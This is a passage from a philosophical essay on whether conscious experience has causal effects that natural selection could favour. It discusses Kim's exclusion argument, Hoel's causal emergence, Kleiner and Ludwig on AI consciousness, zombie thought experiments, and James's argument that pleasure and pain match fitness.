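3. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The hand's movement is a physical event, and P is sufficient for it.
4. An event with one sufficient cause has no other, distinct cause at the same time, except in cases of overdetermination, as when two assassins' bullets reach the victim's heart together.
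5. Pain and neural activity are not like two assassins who happen to fire together every time anyone burns a finger.
6. So M does not cause the hand to move.

The same problem arises if pain acts on other mental states, such as fear, because fear depends on its own neural activity, which by (3) already has a sufficient physical cause.

If the circuits cause everything the algorithm is supposed to cause, then the algorithm itself causes nothing, and experience gains no effects by being identical to it. This threatens the functionalist's answer to the evolutionary puzzle, which is that experience has whatever effects the algorithm has.

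Kim's argument seems to prove too much, because it would also apply to any other property that different arrangements of parts can realise. Jansma and Hoel (2025) calculate in *Engineering Emergence* that there are 4,140 ways to group the states of a system with only eight states, and each grouping gives a possible description of what the system is doing. If only the finest description identifies real causes, almost every science except microphysics studies things that have no effects.

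Kim denied that his argument went this far. A heart weighs about 300 grams and none of its molecules does, so no smaller part can account for the effects of the heart's weight. For properties defined by a causal role, he proposed identifying each instance with whatever fills the role in that creature. Human pain would then be one neural property and Martian pain another. Both would have effects, but humans and Martians would have only the word "pain" in common. Kim thought this treatment worked for beliefs and desires. In *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005) he argued that it fails for felt qualities, because nobody can define how pain feels by what pain does. He reluctantly concluded that these qualities have no effects, which left him close to epiphenomenalism about experience.

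### Properties defined by their effects

In *Can the Mind Change the World?* (1990), Block raised a further problem that would remain even if Kim's argument failed. Molière mocked doctors who explained that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". To be dormitive is to have some property that causes sleep, and that property may be one chemical in one pill and a different chemical in another. The chemical makes the patient sleep, and it would be odd to add that being dormitive does too.

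Functionalism seems to put pain in the same position. If being in pain is being in some state or other that injury causes and that makes a creature wince, then the state causes the wincing, and the property of being in pain does not. Such a property can have effects when somebody recognises it. For example, a patient who knows that a pill is a sleeping pill may fall asleep because of that belief. But a burnt hand doesn't move because anyone has recognised that its owner is in pain.

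A property defined by certain effects also does not cause effects that the definition leaves out, such as having more offspring. Suppose a sleeping pill makes someone miss a train. The chemical caused the sleep and the sleep caused the delay, so the pill's being dormitive still caused nothing. The same reasoning applies if pain helps an animal reproduce by making it pull away from fires.

David Lewis avoided the problem by identifying pain with the state that fills the role, which in humans may be the firing of certain neurons. Pain can then cause wincing, but it is no longer a higher-level property that a Martian could share. A functionalist who wants pain to be both shareable and a cause of behaviour needs another answer.

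An algorithm is a more promising candidate for a cause than dormitivity because it has parts. Calling a pill dormitive doesn't explain how it works. A description of merge sort specifies which comparisons to make and in what order, and its speed follows from these steps without being part of the definition. Given 1,000 items, bubble sort may need 499,500 comparisons, while merge sort always needs fewer than 9,000. If both programs run on the same laptop, the transistors can't explain the difference, because they are the same. Block's objection is therefore much stronger against pain defined only by injury and wincing than against a detailed organisation. But the added detail doesn't answer Kim's argument, because on any particular run the charges in the laptop's memory are sufficient for every step.

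### Does the lower level exclude the higher one?

In *Program Explanation* (1990), Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit agree with Kim that the lower-level property, not the higher-level one, causes the effect, but they argue that the higher-level property can still explain it. Suppose water boiling in a sealed flask cracks the glass. Particular molecules break the glass by striking it, but the temperature makes it almost certain that some molecules or other will strike hard enough. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature "programs for" the crack. In the same way, entering a prime number guarantees that the dominoes will fall in some sequence that leaves the last one standing.

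Program explanation requires only that a higher-level property guarantee the presence of some lower-level cause, and this may be all that an evolutionary explanation needs. If having a certain algorithm guarantees that some circuit will pull the paw out of the fire, animals with the algorithm will do better than animals without it. But the standard is easy to meet. Being dormitive, or sleep-inducing, also guarantees that a pill contains something that causes sleep. And if experience were something beyond the brain's organisation, but a law of nature tied each kind of experience to one kind of organisation, pain would guarantee the presence of a state that moves the paw even if pain itself did nothing. Program explanation can't distinguish that situation from one in which pain helps move the paw.

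Stephen Yablo makes a stronger claim for higher-level properties in *Mental Causation* (1992). He describes a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and pecks at a scarlet triangle. The scarlet colour was sufficient for the peck, but the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle. Yablo holds that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning it should include what the effect depended on and leave out detail that made no difference. Red is therefore proportional to the peck, and scarlet is too specific. In the domino example, the exact sequence of falls produced by 641 is also too specific, because 643 is prime too and would have left the domino standing after a different sequence.

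Yablo's view also gives a reason to reject Kim's fourth premise. Being scarlet is one way of being red, so scarlet and red aren't rival causes of the peck, as two bullets might be rival causes of a death. If a certain pattern of firing is one way of being in pain, the pattern and the pain aren't rival causes either.

The comparison with colours is imperfect. Scarlet and crimson differ in hue and brightness, as colours in general do, whereas a neuron and a silicon chip that fill the same role may differ in almost every other respect. Which cause is proportional also depends on how we describe the effect. Explaining why a domino early in the chain fell after exactly 3.2 seconds, for example, requires the details of the sequence. But a higher-level cause suits evolutionary questions fairly well, because survival usually depends on whether the paw left the fire in time and not on the exact path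 it took.

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward proposes that one variable causes another if, in some circumstances, an intervention that changes the first would change the second. The intervention must affect the second variable only through the first. Replacing 641 with 640 changes whether the domino falls, so by this test, whether the number is prime is a cause of whether the domino falls. The test doesn't require primality to add any force to those the individual dominoes exert.

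Michael Baumgartner objected that such an experiment is impossible for mental causes. To show that pain moves the hand, an experimenter would have to change the pain while holding other possible causes fixed, including the neural activity that realises the pain. But the pain can't change while that activity stays the same. Woodward replied that it makes no sense to hold fixed something that has to change along with the variable under test. A doctor testing whether lowering a patient's temperature relieves a headache doesn't try to keep the motion of every molecule the same.

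Woodward's reply works only where the higher-level property's dependence on the lower level is not causal. If experience is the brain's organisation at some level, then changing the experience changes the organisation, and any resulting change in behaviour counts as an effect of experience. If the organisation instead produces experience as a further thing, the two are separate variables. The experimenter should then hold the organisation fixed, and changing the experience alone might not affect behaviour. Woodward's test therefore defends algorithms against Kim's argument, but applying it to experience requires first deciding whether experience is part of the algorithm.

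### Selection for size and selection of green balls

The philosopher Elliott Sober introduced a distinction in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) that puts the problem in biological terms. He describes a toy with several levels, with holes that get smaller towards the bottom. It contains balls of different sizes, and all the balls of one size have the same colour. The smallest are green. When a child shakes the toy, only the green balls reach the bottom.

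In Sober's terms, there is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* being small. "Selection of" refers to the objects that get through, and "selection for" refers to the property that gets them through. Repainting the balls would confirm that size matters and colour doesn't, because small balls painted red would still reach the bottom and large balls painted green would not.

The same test can show whether selection favours a functional property or the material that realises it. White fur hides an Arctic fox in snow and white feathers hide a ptarmigan, so either material will do as long as it matches the snow. Now suppose that some animals run an efficient alarm algorithm on one kind of neural circuit and others run it on another kind. If both groups leave more offspring than rivals whose circuits have the same components in a less useful arrangement, there is selection for the algorithm,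 and the type of circuit is like the colour of the balls. In a real case of this kind, octopuses and vertebrates both evolved eyes with a lens that focuses an image, although their light-sensitive cells are built differently.

Kim's argument relies on distinguishing pain from any one pattern of neural activity, and multiple realisation is the reason for doing so. But multiple realisation also counts in favour of treating the higher-level property as a cause. If many different circuits would have brought the same advantage, what they share explains that advantage better than anything peculiar to one of them. Selection may also act on the circuits themselves, for example by favouring those that use less energy to run the same algorithm.

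Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini doubted that biologists are entitled to this distinction. In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), they asked how selection could favour polar bears for matching their surroundings and not for being white, when every bear with one property has the other. But the two properties wouldn't go together on brown ground, where white bears would be easy to see and brown bears would not. Selection can favour one property and not the other without a mind to tell them apart, just as the toy sorts by size without one.

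Sober's distinction doesn't make every functional property a cause. He denied that an organism's overall fitness causes it to survive and reproduce, because fitness is just its ability to do so, much as a drug's dormitivity is just its ability to cause sleep. Anyone who claims that selection favoured an algorithm needs to describe the algorithm's steps and show how they helped, rather than define it as whatever makes an animal behave adaptively.

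If experience is the organisation that selection favoured, then selection favoured experience too, just as a toy that sorts balls by size also sorts them by diameter. If experience only accompanies that organisation, it is like the colour green in the toy, which has no effect on the sorting. Repainting the balls would show whether colour matters. But nobody knows how to change an animal's experience while leaving the organisation of its brain unchanged, and thought experiments about replacing neurons suggest that the animal would behave the same way if someone did.

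### Can a coarser description contain stronger causes?

The replies to Kim so far argue that the higher level can count as a cause alongside the lower one. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, argues that causal relationships at the higher level can be stronger than those at the lower level. He calls this causal emergence and measures it with effective information. This is how much, on average, knowing which state a system was put into reduces uncertainty about what it will do next, if it is put into each possible state equally often.

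A system with four states illustrates this. From state 1, 2 or 3, it moves at random to any of those three. If it starts in state 4, it stays there.

| Present state | Next is 1 | Next is 2 | Next is 3 | Next is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The calculation uses bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss:

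1. If someone puts the system into a state chosen at random, all four states are equally likely to come next. The uncertainty about the next state is log<sub>2</sub>(4) = 2 bits.
2. Choosing state 1, 2 or 3 leaves three equally likely outcomes, so log<sub>2</sub>(3) ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty remain. The choice has removed about 0.42 bits.
3. Choosing state 4 leaves no uncertainty, so it has removed all 2 bits.
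4. The effective information is the average over the four choices, which is 2 − 0.75 × log<sub>2</sub>(3) ≈ 0.81 bits.

We can now group states 1, 2 and 3 as A and call state 4 B. A always leads to A, and B to B. If someone chooses A or B with equal probability, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the next state, and knowing the choice removes all of it. The effective information is therefore 1 bit, more than in the detailed description.

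The grouped description has fewer states, so it can contain at most 1 bit, but it uses all of that capacity. The detailed description can contain 2 bits but uses only about 41% of its capacity. Hoel compares this to how an error-correcting code gets a message reliably through a noisy channel. As more states that move at random among themselves are added, the detailed description approaches 0 bits while the grouped one stays at 1.

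Grouping states can raise effective information even in a system without randomness. Hoel also describes six deterministic logic gates whose effective information rises from 2.43 to 3 bits after grouping. At the finer level, several states lead to the same next state, so it matters less which of them the system was in. There is no such gain if every state leads to a different next state. Brains are noisy, and many different patterns of input can make a neuron fire, so brains might well have the kind of structure that allows a gain.

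#### Is the comparison fair?

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, Aaronson took Hoel to be claiming that scientific reductionism is false. According to Hoel's *A primer on causal emergence*, Aaronson's main criticism was that Hoel used different interventions at the two levels. In the four-state system, the gain disappears when both levels use the same interventions. Choosing A and B equally often means choosing state 4 half the time and each of the other states one sixth of the time. With these probabilities, the detailed description also contains exactly 1 bit. If all four states are instead equally likely, A comes up three times as often as B, and the grouped description contains only 0.81 bits.

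Hoel replied that it would be absurd to use the same interventions at both levels. To measure how strongly a light switch controls a bulb, experimenters would have to weight "up" and "down" by the number of ways of arranging the atoms in each position, whereas in practice they just try the switch both ways. This is a reasonable defence of how people test switches, but it also suggests that the extra 0.19 bits come from a choice about how to test the system rather than from a power that only the grouped states have.

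In *Causal Emergence*, Eberhardt and Lee (2022) found a different problem with Hoel's method, which can group states together even when their effects are quite different. They compare this to measuring total cholesterol. If two types have opposite effects on the heart, nobody can predict what raising the total will do without knowing which type has gone up. Hoel's method still gives a definite answer, because it averages over the grouped states with equal weights. Eberhardt and Lee point out that if one state in a group would kill a caged animal and another would leave it alive, the average implies that the animal ends up half dead.

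*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) answers some of these criticisms with a new measure, which combines how reliably each state leads to a particular effect with how much the effects differ between states. A description no longer scores higher for having more states. Each level contributes the amount by which it raises the score, so a higher level doesn't displace the lower one. In the four-state system, the detailed description scores 0.41 out of 1. Grouping only states 1 and 2 raises this to about 0.58, and adding state 3 to the group raises it to 1. Jansma and Hoel extend this method to every possible grouping. In one system with five states and 52 groupings, only five levels contribute anything.

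Hoel reports that gains can now appear even when the interventions match, and one does appear in the four-state system. If state 4 comes up half the time, both descriptions contain 1 bit, but the detailed description could contain 2 bits and the grouped one only 1. The score rises from 0.5 to 1 only because the grouped description has a lower maximum. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) reports that Renzo Comolatti and Hoel also found causal emergence with many other measures of causation, so the result is not peculiar to one formula. But all such measures may share the feature that a coarser effect is easier to predict.

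Natural selection could favour reliable coarse effects. A predator kills an animal that fails to run, whichever muscle fibres failed to contract, so an animal benefits from a brain in which "danger" reliably leads to "run" despite noise in individual neurons. But its survival depends on how often it meets each situation, and neither of Hoel's measures normally takes that into account. A brain that handled a thousand rare situations perfectly and one common situation badly might score well but soon get the animal killed. A high score also wouldn't show that the brain felt anything, since a thermostat can have reliable coarse states too.

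### Must experience change the dynamics?

Some people will think that all these defences give experience too little to do. On their view, experience makes a difference only if the brain would develop differently over time without it. Kleiner and Ludwig (2024), in *The case for neurons*, call this dynamical relevance and argue that it would rule out consciousness in computers built from ordinary chips.

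They explain the idea with a theory that predicts how a car moves when someone steers, brakes or accelerates. A heavy box in the boot changes the car's path, so the load is dynamically relevant to that theory. The colour of the seats makes no difference and is not. Consciousness is dynamically relevant if conscious systems depart from what a theory that leaves consciousness out would predict. The argument then has three premises:

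1. Engineers design and test processors so that nothing can change the computation they are supposed to carry out.
2. If consciousness is dynamically relevant and an AI system is conscious, then something changes that system's computation.
3. AI systems run on such processors.

It follows that if consciousness is dynamically relevant, AI systems are not conscious. The first premise describes normal practice in the chip industry, where engineers use simulations to check a design before manufacture and then test the finished chip. They have to control quantum tunnelling, for instance, because electrons that leak through a transistor's insulating layer could alter a result. Kleiner and Ludwig accept that the tests miss some errors but expect these to be mostly random, whereas the effects of consciousness should be systematic.

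One objection to the second premise is that consciousness might move a few electrons in a chip without changing a single 0 or 1. Kleiner and Ludwig answer that when people ask whether an AI system is conscious, they are asking about its computation, so two chips that carry out the same computation must either both be conscious or both lack consciousness. Suppose that consciousness moves some electrons in one chip, while a second chip carries out the same computation and follows ordinary physics exactly. If the first is conscious, so is the second, but consciousness changes nothing in the second, which contradicts dynamical relevance. Someone who thinks that consciousness depends on the physical details of a chip could deny that the second chip must be conscious if the first is.

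The main question is whether consciousness is dynamically relevant, and Kleiner and Ludwig don't claim to have settled it. They say that consciousness should affect how a system develops if it is to bring any evolutionary advantage. They also point to experiments where a participant presses a button to report seeing a picture. If her experience made no difference to whether she pressed it, no one could learn about her experience from the experiment. In an earlier version of the argument, *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious* (2023), Kleiner and Ludwig called this a very good, if not compelling, reason to accept dynamical relevance. In the later version, they say only that it makes dynamical relevance plausible.

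A functionalist can agree that the participant pressed the button because she saw the picture and still deny that experience is dynamically relevant. On this view, seeing the picture is part of the process that physics already describes. A complete physical theory of her brain would predict the press without mentioning experience, just as a complete theory of the dominoes would predict which ones stay standing without mentioning primes. Adding experience to the theory would not change its predictions, because it would only describe at a higher level what the theory already included.

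In the sense that Kleiner and Ludwig's proof requires, consciousness is dynamically relevant only if conscious systems depart from fundamental physics as the theory without consciousness describes it. The proof assumes that the theories without consciousness all agree with one fundamental theory, for which Kleiner and Ludwig suggest quantum theory. Quantum theory covers all the particles that carry out a cognitive function, whether or not anyone describes them as doing so. Kleiner and Ludwig seem at one point to include functionalist views of consciousness. They say that consciousness is dynamically relevant if it is a cognitive function that unconscious systems lack, since a theory of the brain that left this function out would make different predictions. Such a theory would make different predictions because it would be wrong about the brain. Kleiner and Ludwig themselves say that their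 definition doesn't cover cases in which one thing is the basis of another.

The argument does apply to dualists who think that experience intervenes in the brain from outside physics, and to Penrose, who appeals to physics that no computer could simulate. On these views, experience can provide an advantage that no unconscious rival following the known laws of physics would have. But the views require neurons to depart systematically from those laws, and no experiment has found that they do. Functionalists need no such departure, but they have to persuade the critic that the process that led the participant to press the button could not have occurred without her experience of the picture.

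## If an unconscious duplicate would behave the same, what could selection favour?

A critic of functionalism can imagine a double of the participant who pressed the button, with a brain that matches hers atom for atom. The double presses the button at the same moment and reports seeing the same picture, but experiences nothing. Philosophers call such a double a zombie, which *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap* defines as a creature physically identical to a conscious being but not conscious at all. A zombie would run from the same predators as its conscious twin and raise the same number of children. If zombies are possible, it is hard to see how natural selection could have favoured experience itself.

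Some writers also use the word for any unconscious creature that behaves like a conscious one, whatever is inside it. "Behavioural duplicate" is a clearer name for such a creature.

### An advantage that the duplicate would share

In his commentary on Penrose, Zytkow turned the imaginary double into an argument against every scientific account of what consciousness is for:

1. Suppose that science fully explains the brain, identifies conscious states with certain physical structures and measures them.
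2. We can still imagine a creature that matches us on every measurement and obeys the same laws, but has no experience.
3. Any advantage that scientists can describe depends on things they can measure.
4. So the creature has that advantage too, and the advantage does not belong to experience.

The argument applies to any proposed advantage. If experience is said to help animals learn, the unconscious duplicate's brain also contains everything that does the learning. Zytkow found it absurd to conclude that consciousness is useless, and blamed the assumption that science can explain the mind. The computer scientist Robert Wilensky, another of the commentators, drew a different lesson from a similar case. He imagined a universe with the same behaviour as ours but no real mental states, in which Searle would still insist that he had them and that computers did not. Wilensky took this as a reason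 to doubt that scientific progress will leave the everyday concept of consciousness unchanged.

In *Turing Indistinguishability and the Blind Watchmaker*, the cognitive scientist Harnad (2000) challenged readers to describe the advantage of doing something consciously, including the mechanism that makes it possible, and then to explain how that advantage would be lost if exactly the same mechanism did the same thing unconsciously. The apparent benefits of pain, such as resting an injured leg and learning to avoid whatever hurt it, could come from a mechanism that detects damage without any feeling. Harnad asked the same question about fear, attention and memory.

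He compared natural selection to a judge in a Turing test, who has to decide from a candidate's performance whether it has a mind. Harnad distinguished several such tests, each harder to pass than the one before:

| Test | What the candidate must match |
|---|---|
| T2 | a person's written conversation, over a lifetime |
| T3 | everything a person can do, including moving about and handling objects |
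| T4 | the workings of a person's brain as well |
| T5 | a person in every physical respect |

However hard the test, the judge never observes the candidate's feelings. Similarly, selection can favour an animal that avoids injury over one that doesn't, but if two animals avoid injury equally well and only one of them feels pain, the pain gives it no selective advantage. Harnad made the same argument about cases where animals seem to benefit from knowing what others feel, for instance whether a rival is angry. He argued that they only need to detect the signs of anger and respond to them, and that neither they nor the rival has to feel anything.

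In *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness* (1995), the philosophers Flanagan and Polger applied a similar test to existing theories. They defended conscious inessentialism, the view that any intelligent activity people perform consciously could in principle be performed without consciousness. According to one popular theory, the brain does many things at once, and consciousness gives its control centre only the most important information. Flanagan and Polger replied that this explains why the brain selects information, but not why the selected information is conscious. Lust raises the same difficulty. A male luna moth flies for miles towards a female after detecting chemicals she releases, and it is not obvious what he would gain by feeling lust.

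To pass their test, a theory would have to show why a function is performed consciously, and in 1995 they had found no credible theory that did. They suspected that consciousness does help humans to learn, but claimed that evolution might have produced equally intelligent creatures without it. Biologists should therefore explain why it didn't, and determine whether unconscious hominids ever existed and lost out to conscious ones.

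### Same behaviour or same atoms?

Zytkow's lookalike matches us in every physical respect, while Flanagan and Polger mostly discuss creatures that match us in behaviour. Harnad uses both kinds of duplicate. His injured animal keeps exactly the same mechanism, but he also says that evolution could not favour one mechanism over another that produced the same abilities.

A behavioural duplicate can have a completely different mechanism, so its possibility shows little about what experience does in us. Similarly, an electrical computer shows little about what the water does in Block's hydraulic one. Seth (2008) points out in *Functions of Consciousness* that consciousness may be unnecessary for some behaviour and still help to cause it whenever it is present. He adds that, conversely, some behaviour might require brain activity that inevitably produces experience, even though the experience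 itself has no effect.

Selection could also favour a conscious animal over an unconscious one that behaves the same, just as it could favour the more efficient of two algorithms with the same outputs. Harnad's claim that selection could not distinguish the two animals holds only if their mechanisms take the same resources to grow and run, and are equally easy to reach by small mutations. He accepts that selection can act on differences in anatomy and biochemistry when these affect survival.

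Harnad suspects that no unconscious mechanism could do everything a person can do. If so, selection for human abilities was bound to produce experience. On his view, experience would still give no advantage of its own, because the mechanism produces all the behaviour and consciousness merely accompanies it.

A physical duplicate needs exactly as much energy as the original, so selection couldn't favour either one for using less. But showing that an unconscious physical duplicate is possible is much harder. Flanagan and Polger acknowledge in a note that anyone who identifies mental states with brain states will deny that it is. Even a dualist can deny that such a duplicate could be born in our world, if laws of nature tie each kind of experience to a kind of brain.

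Our ancestors therefore need not have competed with zombies. They competed with animals that had different brains, and any that lacked experience also lacked whatever experience depends on in a brain. Imagining a zombie is meant to test which property brought the advantage, like repainting the balls in Sober's toy. The test works only for a property that can be removed on its own. Good eyesight helps an eagle catch rabbits, but we can't test this by imagining an exact physical duplicate without good eyesight, because the duplicate would have it too.

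### What does health add to working organs?

Functionalists think experience is like the eagle's eyesight. If experience is a function that the brain carries out, any exact physical copy of the brain must have it too.

Dennett (1995), in *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies*, defended this reply with "health inessentialism", a parody of Flanagan and Polger's view. In the parody, people need to be healthy to climb Everest or swim the English Channel, but in principle something that wasn't healthy could do these things, so it seems mysterious what health is for. Dennett's point is that this seems mysterious only to someone who thinks of health as an extra component, which could be missing from a body whose heart, lungs and other organs were all working normally. He thinks people make the same mistake about consciousness because they imagine the duplicates carelessly.

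One of Dennett's examples came from Flanagan and Polger. The philosopher Todd Moody had argued that unconscious creatures on a planet of their own would never invent words such as "dream". Flanagan and Polger described how they might. Suppose the creatures recharge at night, and their speech centres sometimes stay active. In the morning they recite the stories this activity produced, and they come to call the stories dreams. Flanagan and Polger thought this possible but extremely unlikely. Dennett objected that if the creatures really behave as we do, they must be exactly as likely as we are to invent the word. By the same reasoning, they would also dread the dentist, write songs about heartbreak and argue about whether zombies are possible.

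Dennett called an unconscious duplicate a "zimbo" if it has information about its own internal states, as any good duplicate of a human would. He used the idea to explain why pain hurts. In a simple animal, a damage sensor may trigger an escape directly. In people, other goals can override this alarm, as when someone holds on to a hot pan because there is a child underneath. The conflict between the alarm and these goals leaves memories, complaints and resolutions to be more careful. Dennett held that the hurting consists of effects like these, so an account of how the machinery behind them evolved also explains why pain hurts. He therefore thought it a mistake to ask for the adaptive advantage of consciousness, which he saw as a collection of capacities that evolved for many different reasons.

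If Dennett is right, the answer to Harnad's challenge is that the same mechanism couldn't do the same thing unconsciously, so there is no question of what would be lost. But the comparison with health doesn't show that he is right. A body whose organs all work properly is healthy more or less by definition, whereas people who find zombies conceivable don't think that "pain" means a struggle between an alarm and rival plans. Dennett asked them for a reason to believe in the difference that did not rely on underestimating zimboes. They can say that they know about the difference from their own experience. He can answer that a zimbo would say the same, but that is true whether or not there is a difference.

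Functionalists can draw a better comparison with scientific discoveries. The ordinary meaning of "water" does not reveal that water is H<sub>2</sub>O, and people who thought water was an element could imagine it without hydrogen, although this was impossible. Zombies might likewise be conceivable but impossible. Harnad, following the philosopher Thomas Nagel, thinks the comparison fails. Chemists replaced one picture of water with another, but with pain, how things appear to someone is exactly what needs explaining, so no second picture can replace the first. This explains why it is so hard to understand how a mental state could be a physical state, but it does not show that the two are different. Harnad himself accepts that they must somehow be the same.

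So functionalists assume, but do not prove, that experience is the function. Zytkow also makes an assumption, because he claims in his second step only that we can imagine the lookalike, while his conclusion follows only if the lookalike is possible. Neither side can therefore use duplicates to refute the other. The functionalist reply also rules out only physical duplicates, so functionalists still have to explain why selection would favour a conscious algorithm over an unconscious one with the same outputs.

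### Could a biological function refute zombies?

Fitch and colleagues, who edited a Royal Society journal issue on the evolution of consciousness, argued that if experience has a function that nothing else performs, a creature without experience could not perform it and would behave differently. Suppose that feeling pain is necessary for learning to avoid the place where an injury happened. A supposed zombie might cry out when injured but would later walk back to the same place, so it would not be a duplicate.

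They admit that this may beg the question, because the zombie thought experiment is meant to show that felt qualities are independent of behaviour and of the brain. They still think it is too early to give up on an explanation. Like Dennett, they compare consciousness to life, which once seemed just as mysterious, and are willing to bet that it can be explained in a similar way.

Their conditional claim is correct, but it would be hard to find evidence that satisfied a believer in zombies. Researchers might find a brain circuit that people need both to feel pain and to learn to avoid its cause. The believer would say that the circuit produces the learning and the pain only accompanies it. Biology's success in explaining life does not settle this either, because biologists mostly had to explain what living things do, such as grow and reproduce.

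Fitch and colleagues go further when they say that any convincing adaptive function for consciousness would call the zombie intuition into question. An adaptation doesn't have to be the only way of doing something: feathers help birds to fly, but bats fly without them. Experience might therefore be an adaptation even if some unconscious animal could in principle have behaved the same way. And even if experience has a function in our world, that wouldn't show that zombies are impossible in worlds with other laws of nature, where many philosophers who find them conceivable would place them.

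### Why does pain go with damage?

William James, the psychologist and philosopher, pointed in *Are We Automata?* (1879) and *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) to a fact about experience that would be very strange if experience added nothing to a working body.

William James was arguing mainly against the biologist T. H. Huxley, who in 1874 had compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which does not help to drive the engine. The view that consciousness has no effects is called epiphenomenalism. James objected that selection could not have favoured a useless consciousness, though an epiphenomenalist can answer that it arose as a by-product. He also made a more specific objection about pleasure and pain. Burns, hunger, suffocation and exhaustion feel bad, while eating when hungry and resting when tired feel good. If feelings affect what animals do, selection can explain this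 match. For example, James noted that an animal that enjoyed suffocation enough to put its head under water would die in four or five minutes. If feelings have no effects, being burnt could have felt delightful and breathing could have been agony, and animals would have behaved and survived just as they do.

*Resolving the evolutionary paradox of consciousness* (Zietsch, 2024) roughly estimates how unlikely this match would be by chance. It lists thirteen situations that would have affected our ancestors' survival or reproduction, from going hungry to winning a public contest. If each were equally likely to feel pleasant, unpleasant or neutral, the chance that all thirteen would feel as they should is (1/3)<sup>13</sup>, or 1 in 1,594,323. This calculation assumes that the thirteen feelings are independent. If a single mechanism makes everything the brain registers as harmful feel bad, one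 chance connection would make all the threats feel bad. The match would still need explaining, but the odds against it may be much shorter than a million to one.

The philosopher Klein (2019), in *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism*, argues that the match is more than unlikely. He identifies three features of the pleasures and pains connected with staying alive:

- They form an inborn pattern, in which some feel worse or better than others.
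- The pattern is systematically linked to the brain states that register harm or benefit.
- It is much the same in all humans.

Klein argues that feelings show the combination of complexity and precision that biologists usually take as evidence of selection. Almost everyone finds a broken leg more painful than a pulled hair, and in general, the greater the threat to the body, the worse the pain. Feelings also differ in kind, since thirst makes people want water and a lack of salt makes them crave salt. The triggerplant shows a similar combination. An insect's weight releases a column that swings up and dabs the insect with pollen. The column and petals have to be just the right size and shape, and selection is the only plausible explanation for that fit.

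James recognised that some feelings could be by-products. He thought a paralysing fear of heights was probably one, because people differ greatly in how strongly they feel it and it seems to do more harm than good. But suffocation feels bad to nearly everyone, and that feeling clearly suits the danger. On Klein's reading, James had reasons for treating the two cases differently.

An epiphenomenalist can accept everything Klein says about complexity and precision and attribute both to the brain. The shadow of a hawk's wing has an intricate outline that matches the wing exactly, although selection shaped only the wing. Pain might follow the brain's record of damage in the same way. But optics explains why a shadow has its shape, and the epiphenomenalist needs a comparable explanation of why the brain's record of damage produces a bad feeling and not a good one.

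### What if feelings worked the other way round?

Robinson (2014), in *James's Evolutionary Argument*, calls the argument formidable but does not think it refutes epiphenomenalism. Epiphenomenalists have to offer another explanation of the match or show that their rivals cannot explain it either. Robinson sees a good case for the second.

Robinson's article replies to the philosopher Joseph Corabi, who had defended James against Robinson in 2008 but by 2014 thought James's argument failed. Corabi complained that James used the evidence too loosely, and wanted to state it in full detail, as a link between one exact type of cut, one exact feeling and one exact movement. Robinson answered that neither natural selection nor any theory of mind predicts such details. Once a cut hurts enough to make an animal pull away, selection puts little pressure on the exact quality of the pain. The fact to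 be explained is the general match between harm and unpleasantness. This seems right, since James's argument never depended on the exact feeling that goes with each injury.

Corabi and Robinson agree on a more serious problem. If feelings are not physical but do affect the body, as interactionist dualists believe, some law of nature must determine what each feeling makes an animal do. The table shows what would happen to an animal under two possible laws.

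| Law of nature | If damage feels bad | If damage feels good |
|---|---|---|
| Bad feelings repel and good feelings attract | It avoids damage and survives | It seeks damage and dies |
| Bad feelings attract and good feelings repel | It seeks damage and dies | It avoids damage and survives |

Selection leaves animals that find damage painful under the first law, and animals that enjoy being burnt but still pull away under the second. It therefore matches feeling to fitness only if the first law holds, and the interactionist has not explained why it does.

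Robinson thinks that physicalists, who hold that experiences are physical, have a similar problem. Suppose unpleasantness turns out to be a certain brain state, which makes animals withdraw. Nobody could have predicted that this state would be unpleasantness and not pleasure. The physicalist has to add the right identity to the theory, just as the interactionist has to add the right law. An epiphenomenalist could equally add a law that the brain states that cause withdrawal also cause unpleasant feelings. On this view, James's alternatives to epiphenomenalism predict the match between feelings and behaviour no better than epiphenomenalism does.

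According to Zietsch, Robinson proposed a more direct answer in 2023, that "pleasure" means whatever feeling the brain's reward system produces when it makes an animal continue or repeat what it is doing. Pleasure would then accompany beneficial things by definition. Zietsch objects that people identify pleasure by how it feels. If the feeling we now have when burnt accompanied the reward system's activity, Robinson's definition would seem to count that feeling as pleasure.

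### Feelings with powers of their own

The philosopher Mørch, in *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers*, accepts these criticisms but thinks one view escapes them. On the phenomenal powers view, pain makes creatures try to avoid it, and pleasure makes them pursue it, because of how each feels. No separate law of nature is needed to connect the feeling with the behaviour. The second row of the table would then be impossible, because nothing that felt like pain could attract an animal by its feel alone. Other motives can still outweigh the pain, as when someone puts up with the sting of cleaning a wound.

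Mørch supports this with an imaginary woman, Maya, who was born unable to feel pain and has never learned that people avoid it. A doctor cures her, and she steps on a nail. Mørch thinks Maya would know at once, from this one experience, that anyone who felt like this would try to make it stop. People do not learn most causes and effects this way. Someone who picked up a stone for the first time could not tell from the feeling of its weight how fast it would fall.

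Given this view and natural selection, we would expect the match. Animals that felt pain when they ate and pleasure when they burnt themselves would die of starvation or burns. Mørch also claims that her explanation is better than adding particular laws or identities, because it uses a single principle and leaves no further question about why pain repels, which she takes to be clear from how pain feels.

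A functionalist can explain Maya's prediction differently. When she steps on the nail, she also notices a strong urge to make the feeling stop. She may be predicting that others will have the same urge, and on a functionalist view the urge is part of what makes the feeling unpleasant. People with a rare condition called pain asymbolia say they feel pain but are not bothered by it. Mørch replies that their pain lacks the unpleasant component, so it does not feel like ordinary pain. The functionalist can agree and add that the missing component is what normally moves people to act.

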